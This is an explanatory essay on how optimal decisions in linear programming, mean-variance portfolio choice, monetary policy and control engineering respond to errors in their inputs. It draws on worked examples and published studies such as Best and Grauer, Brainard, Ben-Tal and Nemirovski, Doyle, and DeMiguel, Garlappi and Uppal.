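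Unlike errors in the profits, errors in the limits change the plan gradually. Between 200 and 400 units of water, with maize at €600, each extra unit lets the farmer switch half a hectare from wheat to maize. But the value of an extra unit of water jumps. It is €200 when the farmer has less than 200 units, €100 between 200 and 400, and zero above 400, when there is enough water to grow maize everywhere. In *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the decisions can jump when the costs or profits change but these marginal values don't, and that the reverse is true when the limits change. Changes in the coefficients of the constraints, such as the amount of water a hectare of maize needs, are the hardest to analyze.

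Much larger models have the same problem. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022) uses a model of the German energy system with about 1,000 technologies. It describes a "penny-switching effect" in linear models of this kind, in which the smallest change in a technology's cost can significantly affect the design of the whole system.

### Near-ties

The farmer's plan jumps when the estimate for maize passes €400 because, at exactly €400, the all-wheat and half-and-half plans earn the same, as does every plan in between. The two plans are very different, but the estimated profit hardly changes when the farmer switches from one to the other.

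The maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, shows how general this is. Suppose that an option's value changes continuously with the option and the inputs, and that the set of permitted options is closed and bounded and doesn't jump as the inputs change. Then the best achievable value also changes continuously with the inputs. Intuitively, if a change in the inputs alters every option's value by at most €50, it can't alter the best achievable value by more than €50.

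The guarantee for the best option is weaker. After a small enough change in the inputs, the new best option must be close to one that was best before. The choice therefore moves only a little if there was a single best option, but if several were tied, it can move to any of them, however far apart they are.

This is why the two-asset portfolio and the farm behave differently. As long as the covariance matrix is invertible, a mean-variance investor has exactly one best portfolio, because mixing two equally good portfolios would reduce risk and give a better one. The weights can therefore change very fast, but they can't jump. In practice, a change as steep as this one may not differ much from a jump.

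Close substitutes also create near-ties. According to *Wasserstein Penalisation as an Endogenous Breadth Constraint in Penalised Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026), the smallest eigenvalue, λ, limits how far a nearly optimal portfolio can be from the best one. In the notation used here, a portfolio whose utility is within ε of the best is at most √(2ε/(γλ)) away from it. This holds for any convex set of permitted portfolios, meaning one that includes every mixture of its members.

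In the two-asset example, if the investor accepts a loss of 0.05 percentage points of utility a year, about 8% of the achievable amount, the holdings can move in opposite directions by 22 percentage points each, from 13% and 13% to 35% and −10%. If they move in the same direction, each can change by less than 4 points. When there are more assets than periods of data, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix is zero, and the formula sets no limit on how far the holdings can move.

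Near-ties can be useful to people who care about more than the score. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites research showing that energy systems can vary widely without large differences in cost, and suggests that a slightly more expensive design may be better in other ways. One method, used in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021), is to find the lowest possible cost, set a limit between 1% and 8% above it, and calculate the smallest and largest amount of each technology that keeps the cost within that limit.

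The range of acceptable plans is also much more stable than the single best plan. Istace and colleagues prove that when costs change, allowing even a tiny tolerance restores continuity. If the farmer accepts any plan within €500 of the best, the list of acceptable plans is almost the same whether the maize estimate is €399 or €401. They argue that the difference between optimal and nearly optimal solutions is often negligible in practice, since data errors and limited solver precision blur it anyway. But a tiny tolerance removes the jump only in a technical sense. To keep the farmer's range of plans stable against errors of €20 a hectare, the tolerance has to be about €1,000.

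### How one estimate can empty half a portfolio

In the best-known study of portfolio sensitivity, *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, Best and Grauer (1991) changed the expected return of one asset at a time and examined the effect on the optimal portfolio. When the only constraint was that the weights add up to 100%, the portfolio's weights, expected return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to the change. When they also ruled out short positions, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return drove half the securities out of the portfolio but left the portfolio's expected return and standard deviation virtually unchanged.

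A simple case shows how securities can drop out of a portfolio so quickly. An investor chooses among ten assets that each have a volatility of 20%, an expected excess return of 5%, and a correlation of 0.95 with each of the others. The investor has a risk aversion of 5, invests everything, and can't sell short. By symmetry, the best portfolio has 10% in each asset.

If the first asset's expected return rises by δ, its weight exceeds each of the others by δ/(5 × 0.04 × 0.05), or 100δ. This is because the total weight is fixed, so the shared risk is the same for every portfolio, and the investor weighs the extra return only against asset-specific risk. With an increase of half a percentage point, the first asset gets 55% and the others get 5% each. With an increase of one percentage point, the first asset gets 100% and the other nine drop out. Volatility rises only from 19.5% to 20%. If the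 assets were less alike, they would drop out one at a time.

In this example the first weight rises in a straight line until the other nine reach zero, then stays at 100%. Best and Grauer's other 1991 paper, *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, shows that the optimal portfolio always follows a path like this as expected returns change, with straight segments that meet at kinks where a constraint starts or stops binding.

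Best and Grauer also derived an upper bound on how far the weights can move. *Discussion of Vallejo, Abacan, and Debuque-Gonzales* (2025), a set of slides about a newer paper, summarizes it as the estimation error times (1 + condition number), divided by the product of risk aversion and the smallest eigenvalue. In the two-asset example, with an error of half a percentage point and a risk aversion of 5, this gives 0.005 × 40 / (5 × 0.002) = 20. The weights actually move by a distance of 0.35, so the bound is correct but, at nearly 60 times that distance, too loose to be informative.

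In the newer paper, Vallejo, Abacan and Debuque-Gonzales derive sharper bounds that hold under any convex constraints and don't require an invertible covariance matrix. When the matrix is invertible, a bound that allows for convex constraints takes a few lines to prove. Let w be the best portfolio for returns μ, w̃ the best for returns μ̃, and d = w̃ − w.

1. Since w is best for μ, moving from w toward w̃ can't help, so (μ − γΣw)′d ≤ 0.
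2. Since w̃ is best for μ̃, moving from w̃ back toward w can't help either, so (μ̃ − γΣw̃)′d ≥ 0.
3. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives γd′Σd ≤ (μ̃ − μ)′d.
4. The left side is at least γλ‖d‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue, and the right side is at most ‖μ̃ − μ‖‖d‖. So ‖d‖ ≤ ‖μ̃ − μ‖/(γλ).

For the same half-point error, this gives 0.5, which is much closer to 0.35. It no longer depends on the condition number, and constraints can't make the worst case worse.

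### Leaving out the return forecasts

Minimizing variance, as some investors do to avoid forecasting returns, doesn't remove the sensitivity. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for portfolios without short positions when every pair of assets has the same correlation. An asset gets a positive weight only if 1 divided by its volatility is above a threshold, which depends on the correlation and on the volatilities of the assets in the portfolio.

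With two assets, the weights are proportional to σ₂/σ₁ − ρ and σ₁/σ₂ − ρ, and if one of these is negative, everything goes into the other asset. Ovalle and colleagues consider volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99, which makes the second weight exactly zero and puts 100% in the first asset. If the first asset's volatility were 1.00, the split would be 50/50, and at 1.01 almost everything would be in the second asset. The weights in their formula change very steeply but continuously, as Berge's theorem implies, although they describe such changes as discontinuous.

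They then simulated an investor who estimates the covariance matrix from the last 63 trading days and rebalances every day for 250 days. With so little data, the ratio of the two estimated volatilities has a standard error of about 1.8%, nearly enough to move the portfolio from one extreme to the other. Turnover, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, averaged 14.23% a day, although the true optimal portfolio never changed. The effect on risk was small because every mix of these two assets has a volatility between 0.99 and 1, so trading costs would do most of the harm to a real investor.

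A second simulation was meant to show that fragility doesn't require a high correlation or similar volatilities. It has three assets with volatilities of 1, 1.8 and 2, and a correlation of 0.48. The formula puts about 95% in the first asset, 5% in the second and nothing in the third. The third asset is just below the threshold, so it repeatedly enters and leaves the estimated portfolio. But daily turnover is only 2.17%, because an asset that has just crossed the threshold has a weight close to zero. So the list of assets can change without changing the portfolio much. Large swings also require a steep slope, which in the two-asset case comes from the high correlation.

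Real companies can also be close substitutes. Ovalle and colleagues built minimum-variance portfolios from seven large companies, using monthly returns from 2018 to January 2025 with the movement of the overall market removed. Visa and Pepsi stayed in the portfolio throughout, and Coca-Cola mostly did, while Mastercard, Shell, Chevron and Exxon Mobil repeatedly entered and left.

### Demanding a higher return

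Some investors set a target return and look for the least risky portfolio that reaches it. In *From Efficient Frontier to Fragile Frontier*, Pellegrino, Vannucci and Siciliano (2026) studied whether these portfolios become less stable as the target rises. They used eight exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, gold and real estate, with no short positions. They varied four inputs at once: the error in the expected returns, the error in the covariance matrix, the cap on any one fund's weight (between 20% and 60%), and the penalty on large weights. For each target, they solved for the portfolio 3,072 times and calculated how much of the variation in the results came from each input.

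| Target return | Average standard deviation of a weight (percentage points) | Standard deviation of the weight on the main US stock fund (percentage points) | Effective number of funds | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (lowest) | 2.9 | 0.8 | 5.95 | Penalty |
| 7.9% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.69 | Penalty |
| 11.1% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.39 | Weight cap |
| 15.6% (highest) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 2.94 | Weight cap |

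The effective number of funds is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it equals the actual number of funds when all the weights are the same. The weights become less stable and more concentrated as the target rises, and the most influential input changes at a target of about 11%.

The results at the highest target make sense because the problem is then nearly a linear program. To reach the highest possible return, an investor must put as much as the cap allows into the fund with the highest expected return, then fill up the next one, and so on, whatever the risk. A small error in the expected returns can change the order of the funds and move a large weight from one to another. Such errors contributed to 93% of the variation in the weight on the US stock fund, roughly equally by themselves and in combination with other inputs. The cap explained 99% of the variation in the effective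 number of funds. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, since a cap of 20% requires at least five funds and a cap of 60% allows as few as two.

The ranking of the inputs is less reliable than the overall pattern. The investor chooses the cap and the penalty, so their influence doesn't come from estimation error. Pellegrino and colleagues also picked the direction of the errors at random, kept it fixed, and varied only their size. In the two-asset example, an error in one direction has 39 times the effect of an equal error in another, so covariance errors may have had little influence in their results because of the direction they drew.

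They then tested ten groups of funds at each of several sizes, with new error directions for each group. At demanding targets, the main influence was most often the cap in groups of 4 funds and the penalty in groups of 8, 12 and 24. The switch to the weight cap at 11% may therefore be specific to the original eight funds and the errors applied to them.

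## When a wrong input costs little and when it costs a great deal

Regret, the difference between achievable and delivered value, depends on how fast value falls when the decision is slightly wrong. How far the chosen option moves is a poor guide to it. A portfolio can change drastically with only a modest loss of value, while a plan that stays the same can fail because some inputs were wrong by a tenth of a percent.

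### Smooth objectives

For the portfolio problem, regret has an exact formula. Suppose the investor knows the covariance matrix Σ but misestimates the expected returns μ by δ. The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹μ/γ, but the investor chooses Σ⁻¹(μ + δ)/γ.

1. The chosen weights differ from the best ones by d = Σ⁻¹δ/γ.
2. The utility of the chosen weights is U(w + d) = U(w) + d′(μ − γΣw) − (γ/2)d′Σd. The middle term is zero, because γΣw = μ at the best weights.
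3. Regret is therefore (γ/2)d′Σd. Substituting for d gives δ′Σ⁻¹δ/(2γ).

The middle term is zero because utility is flat at its peak, so regret grows with the square of the error. In the two-asset example with a risk aversion of 5, overestimating one return by half a percentage point lowers utility by 0.064 points a year, a tenth of the achievable 0.64. An error of a quarter of a percentage point reduces it by only 0.016.

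By the formula, an error of size e in a direction with eigenvalue λ lowers utility by e²/(2γλ). The loss is therefore larger in the flat directions, where λ is small and the holdings can change a lot with little effect on risk. Opposite errors in the two returns move the weights 39 times as far as equal errors of the same sign, and they also lower utility by 39 times as much. If utility fell equally fast in every direction, the loss would be 39², or 1,521, times as large.

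But real estimates have smaller errors in the flat directions, as the two-asset example showed earlier. With T years of data, the variance of the error in a direction is λ/T, so λ cancels and the average regret is 1/(2γT) in every direction. With 25 years of data, the two-asset investor faces the following:

| | Both returns wrong in the same direction | Returns wrong in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
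| Typical error in each return (percentage points) | 3.95 | 0.63 |
| Typical change in each weight (percentage points) | 10 | 63 |
| Average regret (percentage points of utility a year) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Opposite errors cause nearly all the instability in the weights but only half the regret, so eliminating the swings alone would leave the other half. Because the objective is flat, the regret is much smaller than one would expect from the swings, but at 0.8 points it still exceeds the achievable 0.64.

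Even a jump in the plan can cause only a small loss, because it happens where two plans are nearly tied. Suppose the farmer from the earlier example estimates the profit on maize at €410 a hectare when it is really €390. The best plan is 100 hectares of wheat, but the farmer plants 50 hectares of each crop and loses 50 × €10 = €500, or 1.25% of the achievable profit. In a linear program with errors only in the profits, regret is at most the errors multiplied by the changes in the plan, here €20 × 50 = €1,000.

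### When ignoring uncertainty is exactly right

In some problems, a decision-maker who knows that the inputs are uncertain should still act as if they weren't. Suppose a paint factory has to choose its output x before it knows the demand D, and the cost of a mismatch is the square of the difference. The expected cost is

E(x − D)² = (x − E[D])² + Var(D).

The variance of demand adds the same amount to the cost whatever output the factory chooses. The best output is therefore the expected demand, however uncertain demand is. When acting on expected values alone gives the optimal decision, as it does here, the problem has a property called certainty equivalence.

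The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) extended this to a series of decisions. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* showed that, under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The result covers only the first action because later ones should respond to what has happened by then. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil describes first maximizing as if there were no uncertainty, then separately replacing the random variables in the answer with their expectations. He credits Simon with the original theorem and mentions an application to a real paint factory.

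Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the conditions under which more volatile shocks lower the value a decision-maker can expect but don't change the best decision. The objective must be quadratic, the equations that describe how the system changes must be linear, and the random shocks must be normally distributed with a mean of zero. The decision-maker must also know the model, so that only the shocks are uncertain.

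Planning for the expected value can fail badly when producing too much and producing too little have very different costs. Suppose demand for paint is equally likely to be 80 or 120 tonnes, and each unsold tonne costs the factory €100 while each missing tonne costs €900. Producing the expected 100 tonnes then costs €10,000 on average, while producing 120 tonnes costs €2,000.

Replacing an uncertain number with its mean can also mislead when costs are symmetric. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, the decision-maker chooses −1 or +1, and the cost is the distance between that choice and an unknown number. Suppose the number is −1 with 99% probability and 99 with 1% probability, so its mean is 0. The two options look equally good if the mean is used, but the expected cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

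Certainty equivalence also requires each input's expected value, which is its average given everything the decision-maker knows. Even an unbiased estimate can differ from that value, so certainty equivalence doesn't justify using raw estimates. For example, if an asset's average return over 20 years looks implausibly high, the investor should expect a lower future return. The portfolio utility formula is linear in expected returns, so certainty equivalence holds for it, but only if the investor adjusts the estimated returns in this way. The losses calculated earlier come from using unadjusted historical averages.

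### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The paint factory's output doesn't affect how uncertain demand is. In 1967, the American economist William Brainard showed that the answer changes when policymakers are unsure how large an effect their own action will have.

Suppose a central bank expects inflation to be 10 tenths of a percentage point below target. Each step of interest-rate cuts raises inflation by 1 tenth on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 tenths. If the bank takes a steps, the average miss is 10 − a and the standard deviation of the result is 0.5a. The expected squared miss is (10 − a)² + 0.25a², plus the variance of any outside shocks, which the bank can't influence. This is lowest when 2(10 − a) = 0.5a, or a = 8.

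| Steps taken | Average miss, squared | Variance added by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The bank should close only 80% of the gap, because closing the rest would add more variance than it is worth. In general, if the effect has mean m and standard deviation s, the best response is the full response divided by 1 + (s/m)². Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, gives the same 80% when the mean is twice the standard deviation, and 50% when the two are equal. In the second case, the full response is no better than doing nothing.

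Williams adds that policymakers should still respond strongly even when a policy's effects are quite uncertain. A central bank with several instruments should first use the one whose effects it knows best.

Brainard's result became popular with central bankers because it seems to justify the caution they already practise. As president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* cites a 1998 study of the United States in which the best policy, calculated without the uncertainty Brainard studied, reacted more aggressively to shocks than the Federal Reserve had. Allowing for that uncertainty made the best policy somewhat more cautious. That fits Brainard's explanation, but central banks may have other reasons to move slowly, such as protecting banks from sudden changes in their funding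 costs.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Brainard's own paper contains exceptions. If the size of the gap is also uncertain and has covariance c with the effect of the policy, the best number of steps in the example becomes (10 + c)/1.25. With a standard deviation of 10 for the gap and a correlation of 0.8, c is 4 and the bank should take 11.2 steps. The policy then tends to be stronger when the gap is larger, so taking more steps works as a hedge. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) explains how this correlation can arise. If inflation reacts more strongly to demand than the bank thought, both the original shock and the bank's rate cut have larger effects.

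Policymakers may also be unsure how long a problem will last. Suppose a share p of this year's inflation gap carries over to next year. If p is known to be 0.5, next year's squared gap is 25% of this year's. If p has a mean of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared gap is 50% of this year's. Uncertainty about persistence therefore makes it riskier to leave the gap open, unlike uncertainty about the policy's effect, which makes large actions riskier.

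Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found in simple models that optimal policy is weaker when the policy's effect is uncertain and stronger when persistence is uncertain. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, estimated a model of the euro area and concluded that high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices evolve calls for raising interest rates earlier.

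A limit on future action can have a similar effect. When interest rates are near zero, a central bank can easily raise them if the economy turns out stronger than expected, but it can't cut them much if the economy turns out weaker. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) simulated American policy in this situation and found that, under the best policy, the bank waited two to three quarters longer to raise rates than it would have if it had ignored the uncertainty. It then had to be ready to raise them quickly once the danger had passed.

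Caution can also backfire when other people anticipate it. In the example, a bank that surprises everyone takes 8 steps and leaves inflation 2 tenths below target on average. But if businesses and workers see the shock coming, they expect the shortfall and set lower prices and wages, which widens the gap. In Dupraz and colleagues' model, people end up expecting inflation to be 2.5 tenths below target, so the gap grows to 12.5 tenths. Closing 80% of it takes 10 steps. The bank would take the same number of steps if it ignored the uncertainty, yet inflation is still 2.5 tenths below target on average.

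This result assumes that the bank takes expectations as given each time it decides. A bank that could credibly commit to a policy in advance would respond fully to shocks that people foresee. The Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) adds that, when people take time to learn about a shock, the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually set the rate it would have set without concern about uncertainty.

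In the speech *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, Federal Reserve vice chair Jefferson (2024) gives an example of each kind of response. In the late 1990s, Alan Greenspan repeatedly persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising rates, and inflation fell while employment grew. In the crisis of autumn 2008, the Federal Reserve quickly cut rates to almost zero, partly because it might soon have no room to cut further. Jefferson concludes that the right response to uncertainty depends on the circumstances. The models suggest that it depends on whether the uncertainty makes it riskier to act or to wait.

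### Hard limits

In all these examples, a small mistake does little harm. It can do much more when a plan has to stay within a limit, and optimal plans tend to meet their limits exactly because using any spare room would usually improve the score. In the farm example, with maize at €600 a hectare, each spare unit of water is worth another €100. If a linear program that chooses n quantities has an optimal plan, it has one that meets at least n limits exactly, including the limits that keep each quantity from being negative.

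The farmer's best plan, 50 hectares of each crop, uses all 300 units of water. If a hectare of maize really needs 4.1 units instead of 4, the plan needs 305. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a plan that exactly meets a limit has a 50% chance of breaking it. With ten such limits and independent errors, the chance of keeping within all of them is about one in a thousand. The farmer loses very little if he can buy 5 more units of water, but may lose a lot if the crop fails without them.

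*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) illustrates this with PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Many of the weights, such as 8.598819, probably describe some technology or forecast and are unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits.

The optimal plan meets this constraint exactly. On the left-hand side, negative terms totaling about 104,935 offset one positive term of about 104,958. If each uncertain weight can be wrong by 0.1%, the sum can be wrong by up to 105, or 450% of the required amount. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan violated the constraint in half the draws and fell short by more than 150% of the requirement in 18% of all draws. They report a mean violation of 125%. Judging by the printed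 coefficients, this is the average over the draws that violate the constraint, and the average over all draws is about 63%.

PILOT4 comes from NETLIB, a well-known collection of test problems. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 linear programs from the collection. They had no record of which numbers were uncertain, so as a rule of thumb they treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact, and all other coefficients as uncertain. With random errors of 0.01%, the optimal plan violated some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems, and by more than 100% in six of those. The worst violation was 210,000%, in PILOT4. It must have been in a different constraint from the one above, where errors of 0.01% can cause a violation of at most 45%.

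These percentages may overstate the problem, because they compare the shortfall with the required amount, which can be tiny relative to the quantities involved. In the PILOT4 constraint, a 125% violation is a shortfall of about 29 units between two totals of roughly 105,000, or 0.03% of either total. Ben-Tal and colleagues call such a plan "practically meaningless", but that is true only if nobody can make up the shortfall. The other 77 problems stayed below the 50% mark. Still, an optimizer's output doesn't show which kind of problem it has solved.

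The fixed plan fails here, but the best achievable value hardly changes, because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found plans for the same problems that withstand data errors of 0.1% and lose less than 1% of the objective. A planner who only checks how the optimal value changes with the data could therefore miss that the plan can fail.

### Fragile designs without a broken limit

A fixed plan can also be fragile because it relies on large quantities canceling out. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings, choosing how much to amplify each one. They wanted a nearly uniform signal within 13 degrees of vertical and as little signal as possible at low angles. With the exact amplifications, the strongest unwanted signal was 0.018, compared with about 1 in the intended direction. When they added random errors of up to 0.1% to the amplifications,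 the strongest unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536.

For errors that small to do so much damage, the absolute values of the amplifications must add up to more than 100,000, with the positive and negative ones almost canceling. The optimizer uses small differences between similar rings, much as the earlier investor bought one asset and shorted a nearly identical one. Risk limited the size of the investor's bet, but nothing in the antenna problem penalizes large amplifications.

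Replacing the hard limits with a smooth objective doesn't fix this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed the antenna to minimize the typical difference from an ideal signal pattern. That difference was 0.014 without errors, but between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of up to 0.1%. Regret in a smooth problem grows with the square of the error, but a small error can still matter if the value falls steeply enough.

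A design can also be fragile because the optimizer removed whatever the assumed conditions didn't require. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a framework of thin bars, fixed at one end, to be as rigid as possible under one load. Under a stray load with 1% of that force, in a different direction, the framework's compliance (a measure of how much the structure gives way) was 17 times as large as under the intended load. Bars that would have resisted the stray load contribute nothing against the intended one, so an optimizer with a fixed amount of material leaves them out.

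### Feedback

In a feedback system, the result of each action affects the next one, so a small error can build up. Suppose a deviation doubles every second if left alone, and a controller measures it and applies a correction of twice its size. If the correction works as assumed, the deviation disappears in one step. If the correction has only 60% of the assumed effect, 80% of the deviation remains after each second, so it still dies out. But at 40% of the assumed effect, the deviation grows by 20% a second and is 95 times its original size after 25 seconds. The deviation shrinks above 50% and grows below it, so near that point a tiny difference in the correction's effect determines whether the system slowly recovers or runs away.

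A control system's stability margin is the error it can tolerate before becoming unstable. The linear-quadratic regulator, a widely used optimal controller, has a generous margin. When it can measure every relevant variable exactly, it stays stable as long as its action has more than half the assumed effect, with no upper limit on that effect.

Real controllers usually have noisy measurements of only some variables, so a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state from those measurements. LQG control makes the same assumptions as Simon and Theil, so certainty equivalence holds and the optimal controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the guaranteed margin is lost when the filter is added.

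Doyle proved this with a system of two variables, only one of which the controller measures. The designer puts a weight q on keeping deviations small and assumes that outside disturbances have strength σ. The system becomes unstable if the control action exceeds its assumed strength by more than a fraction 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

| q and σ | Upper limit on the tolerable excess strength |
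|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The tolerance for an action that is weaker than assumed also shrinks toward zero. Doyle noted that engineers often raised q and σ because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors, but in this example it makes the controller more sensitive.

The filter removes the guarantee because it uses the assumed strength of the control action to predict how the system will respond. If the true strength is different, each action makes the estimate wrong, and the controller bases its next action on that wrong estimate. This doesn't contradict certainty equivalence, which covers uncertainty about shocks and the current state but assumes the model is known, including the strength of the control action.

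Doyle's result shows that an optimal LQG controller can still be fragile, though not every one is, so engineers have to test the margins of each design. Doyle also suggested designing the filter as if there were additional disturbances, which makes it somewhat less accurate under the assumed model. In his example, this restores almost the full margin if the fictitious disturbances are very strong and enter the system at the same point as the control action.

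## How much estimation error has cost in portfolio choice

The formulas so far predict heavy losses for an investor who estimates returns from a few years of data. Finance researchers have measured these losses for more than forty years. They can calculate regret exactly in simulations, where they know the true inputs. When they use historical returns, they compare the optimizer's portfolio with a simple alternative, usually an equal amount in every asset, because the true inputs are unknown.

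### Simulations with known answers

Jobson and Korkie's 1981 paper, *Putting Markowitz Theory to Work*, set the pattern for simulations like Broadie's and Michaud's. They used 20 American stocks and 60 months of returns. According to Michaud and Michaud's *Equity Optimization Issues V* (2005), the optimized portfolios had little or no investment value on average without limits on short positions, and equal weights did far better. The earlier formula for delivered utility suggests a similar result. With 20 assets and five years of data, N/T is 4, so the achievable Sharpe ratio would have to be above 2 for the optimized portfolio to beat cash.

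### Which errors cost the most

Ziemba, in *The Great Investors, Their Methods and How We Evaluate Them*, describes an experiment that he and Vijay Chopra published in 1993. They took ten large American companies and treated estimates from 1980s data as the true inputs. They then added errors to the expected returns by multiplying each one by 1 + kZ, where Z is a standard normal random number and k, which sets the size of the error, ranged from 5% to 20%. They optimized a portfolio using the altered returns and measured the investor's loss as a percentage of the best portfolio's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that would give the investor the same utility. They did the same for errors in variances and in covariances.

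The table shows the ratio of the loss from one kind of error to the loss from another kind of the same percentage size. A risk tolerance of 50 corresponds to a risk aversion of 4 in the notation used here.

| Risk tolerance | Risk aversion | Means vs. variances | Means vs. covariances | Variances vs. covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 3.22 | 5.38 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 10.98 | 22.50 | 2.05 |
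| 75 | 2.7 | 21.42 | 56.84 | 2.68 |

Ziemba summarizes this as a ratio of roughly 20:2:1, which fits only the middle row. The ratio depends so much on risk tolerance because, as shown earlier, an error E in the covariance matrix acts like an error of −γEw in the expected returns. When the weights must add up to 100%, w is about the same size for every investor. Halving risk aversion therefore halves the equivalent return error, which divides the loss by about four. In the table, lowering risk aversion from 8 to 4 multiplies the ratio of means to covariances by 4.2.

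Chopra and Ziemba gave every input the same percentage error, but in practice estimates of means are much less accurate than estimates of variances. For a stock with an expected monthly return of 1.5% and a volatility of 7%, ten years of data give a standard error of about 43% of the mean and 13% of the variance. Since losses grow with the square of the error, the loss from errors in means, relative to the loss from errors in variances, could be about ten times what the table shows.

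The Chopra–Ziemba result holds when there are only a few assets. Michaud and Michaud, who call it a fallacy, point out that the number of covariances grows much faster than the number of means. For 500 stocks, an investor needs 500 expected returns but 125,250 variances and covariances, and commercial risk models typically use only 60 months of data. They cite simulations by Philippe Jorion in which errors in the covariance matrix often mattered more than errors in the means.

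Michaud and Michaud also object that Chopra and Ziemba's experiment never measured how the wrongly chosen portfolios performed, but this seems mistaken. If Chopra and Ziemba had valued those portfolios using the wrong returns, the optimizer's curse would have produced an average gain. They found losses, as expected if they used the true inputs, in which case they were measuring regret.

### Fourteen methods against equal weights

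*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) is the best-known test on real returns. It compared equal weighting, or the 1/N rule, with 14 other ways of choosing a portfolio on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), gives the details. In each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month. These are some of the monthly Sharpe ratios for plug-in mean-variance optimization:

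| Assets | Optimized, in-sample | Optimized, out of sample | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US sectors and the US market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Twenty groups of US stocks and four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

DeMiguel and colleagues treat the in-sample figure as the Sharpe ratio without estimation error, but it is too high because it is calculated from the same data used to choose the portfolio. If the country data cover thirty years, the earlier formula suggests that the achievable ratio was about 0.14 rather than 0.21. Even an investor who knew the true inputs would then have gained very little over equal weights.

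The out-of-sample results are still terrible, and the weights help explain why. In the country data, the weight on the world index ranged from −148,195% to +116,828%. In *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation: What If We Can Forecast?*, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell blame how DeMiguel and colleagues made the weights add up to 100%. Suppose the optimizer puts 50% of the investor's money in one asset, −49.9% in another, and the rest in cash. The risky holdings add up to 0.1%, so scaling them up to 100% gives weights of 50,000% and −49,900%. A few months with such positions can largely determine the Sharpe ratio of the whole record.

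No real investor would hold such a portfolio, so this is a fair criticism of the figures in the table. But the scaling can't fully explain them, because DeMiguel and colleagues report similar results when the investor can also hold cash and no scaling is needed.

Most of the other methods were designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. The best of them mostly did not use expected returns. Minimizing variance without short positions, for example, gave a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets reported in detail, though the difference was rarely statistically significant.

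That last result is weaker evidence against optimization than it seems. With twenty years of monthly returns and a correlation of 0.8 between two strategies, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.04. If equal weights have a true monthly ratio of 0.15, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.19 is about a quarter better, but the difference would usually not be statistically significant.

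### Where the 3,000 months come from

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, for plug-in optimization to beat equal weights on average, an investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

If the investor knows the covariance matrix, optimization is expected to beat equal weights only when the squared Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio exceeds that of equal weights by more than N/M, where N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. With monthly ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, for example, 25 assets require 25 / (0.15² − 0.12²), or about 3,100 months. If the best portfolio had a ratio of 0.30, they would require about 330 months. The required number of months therefore depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio is than equal weights.

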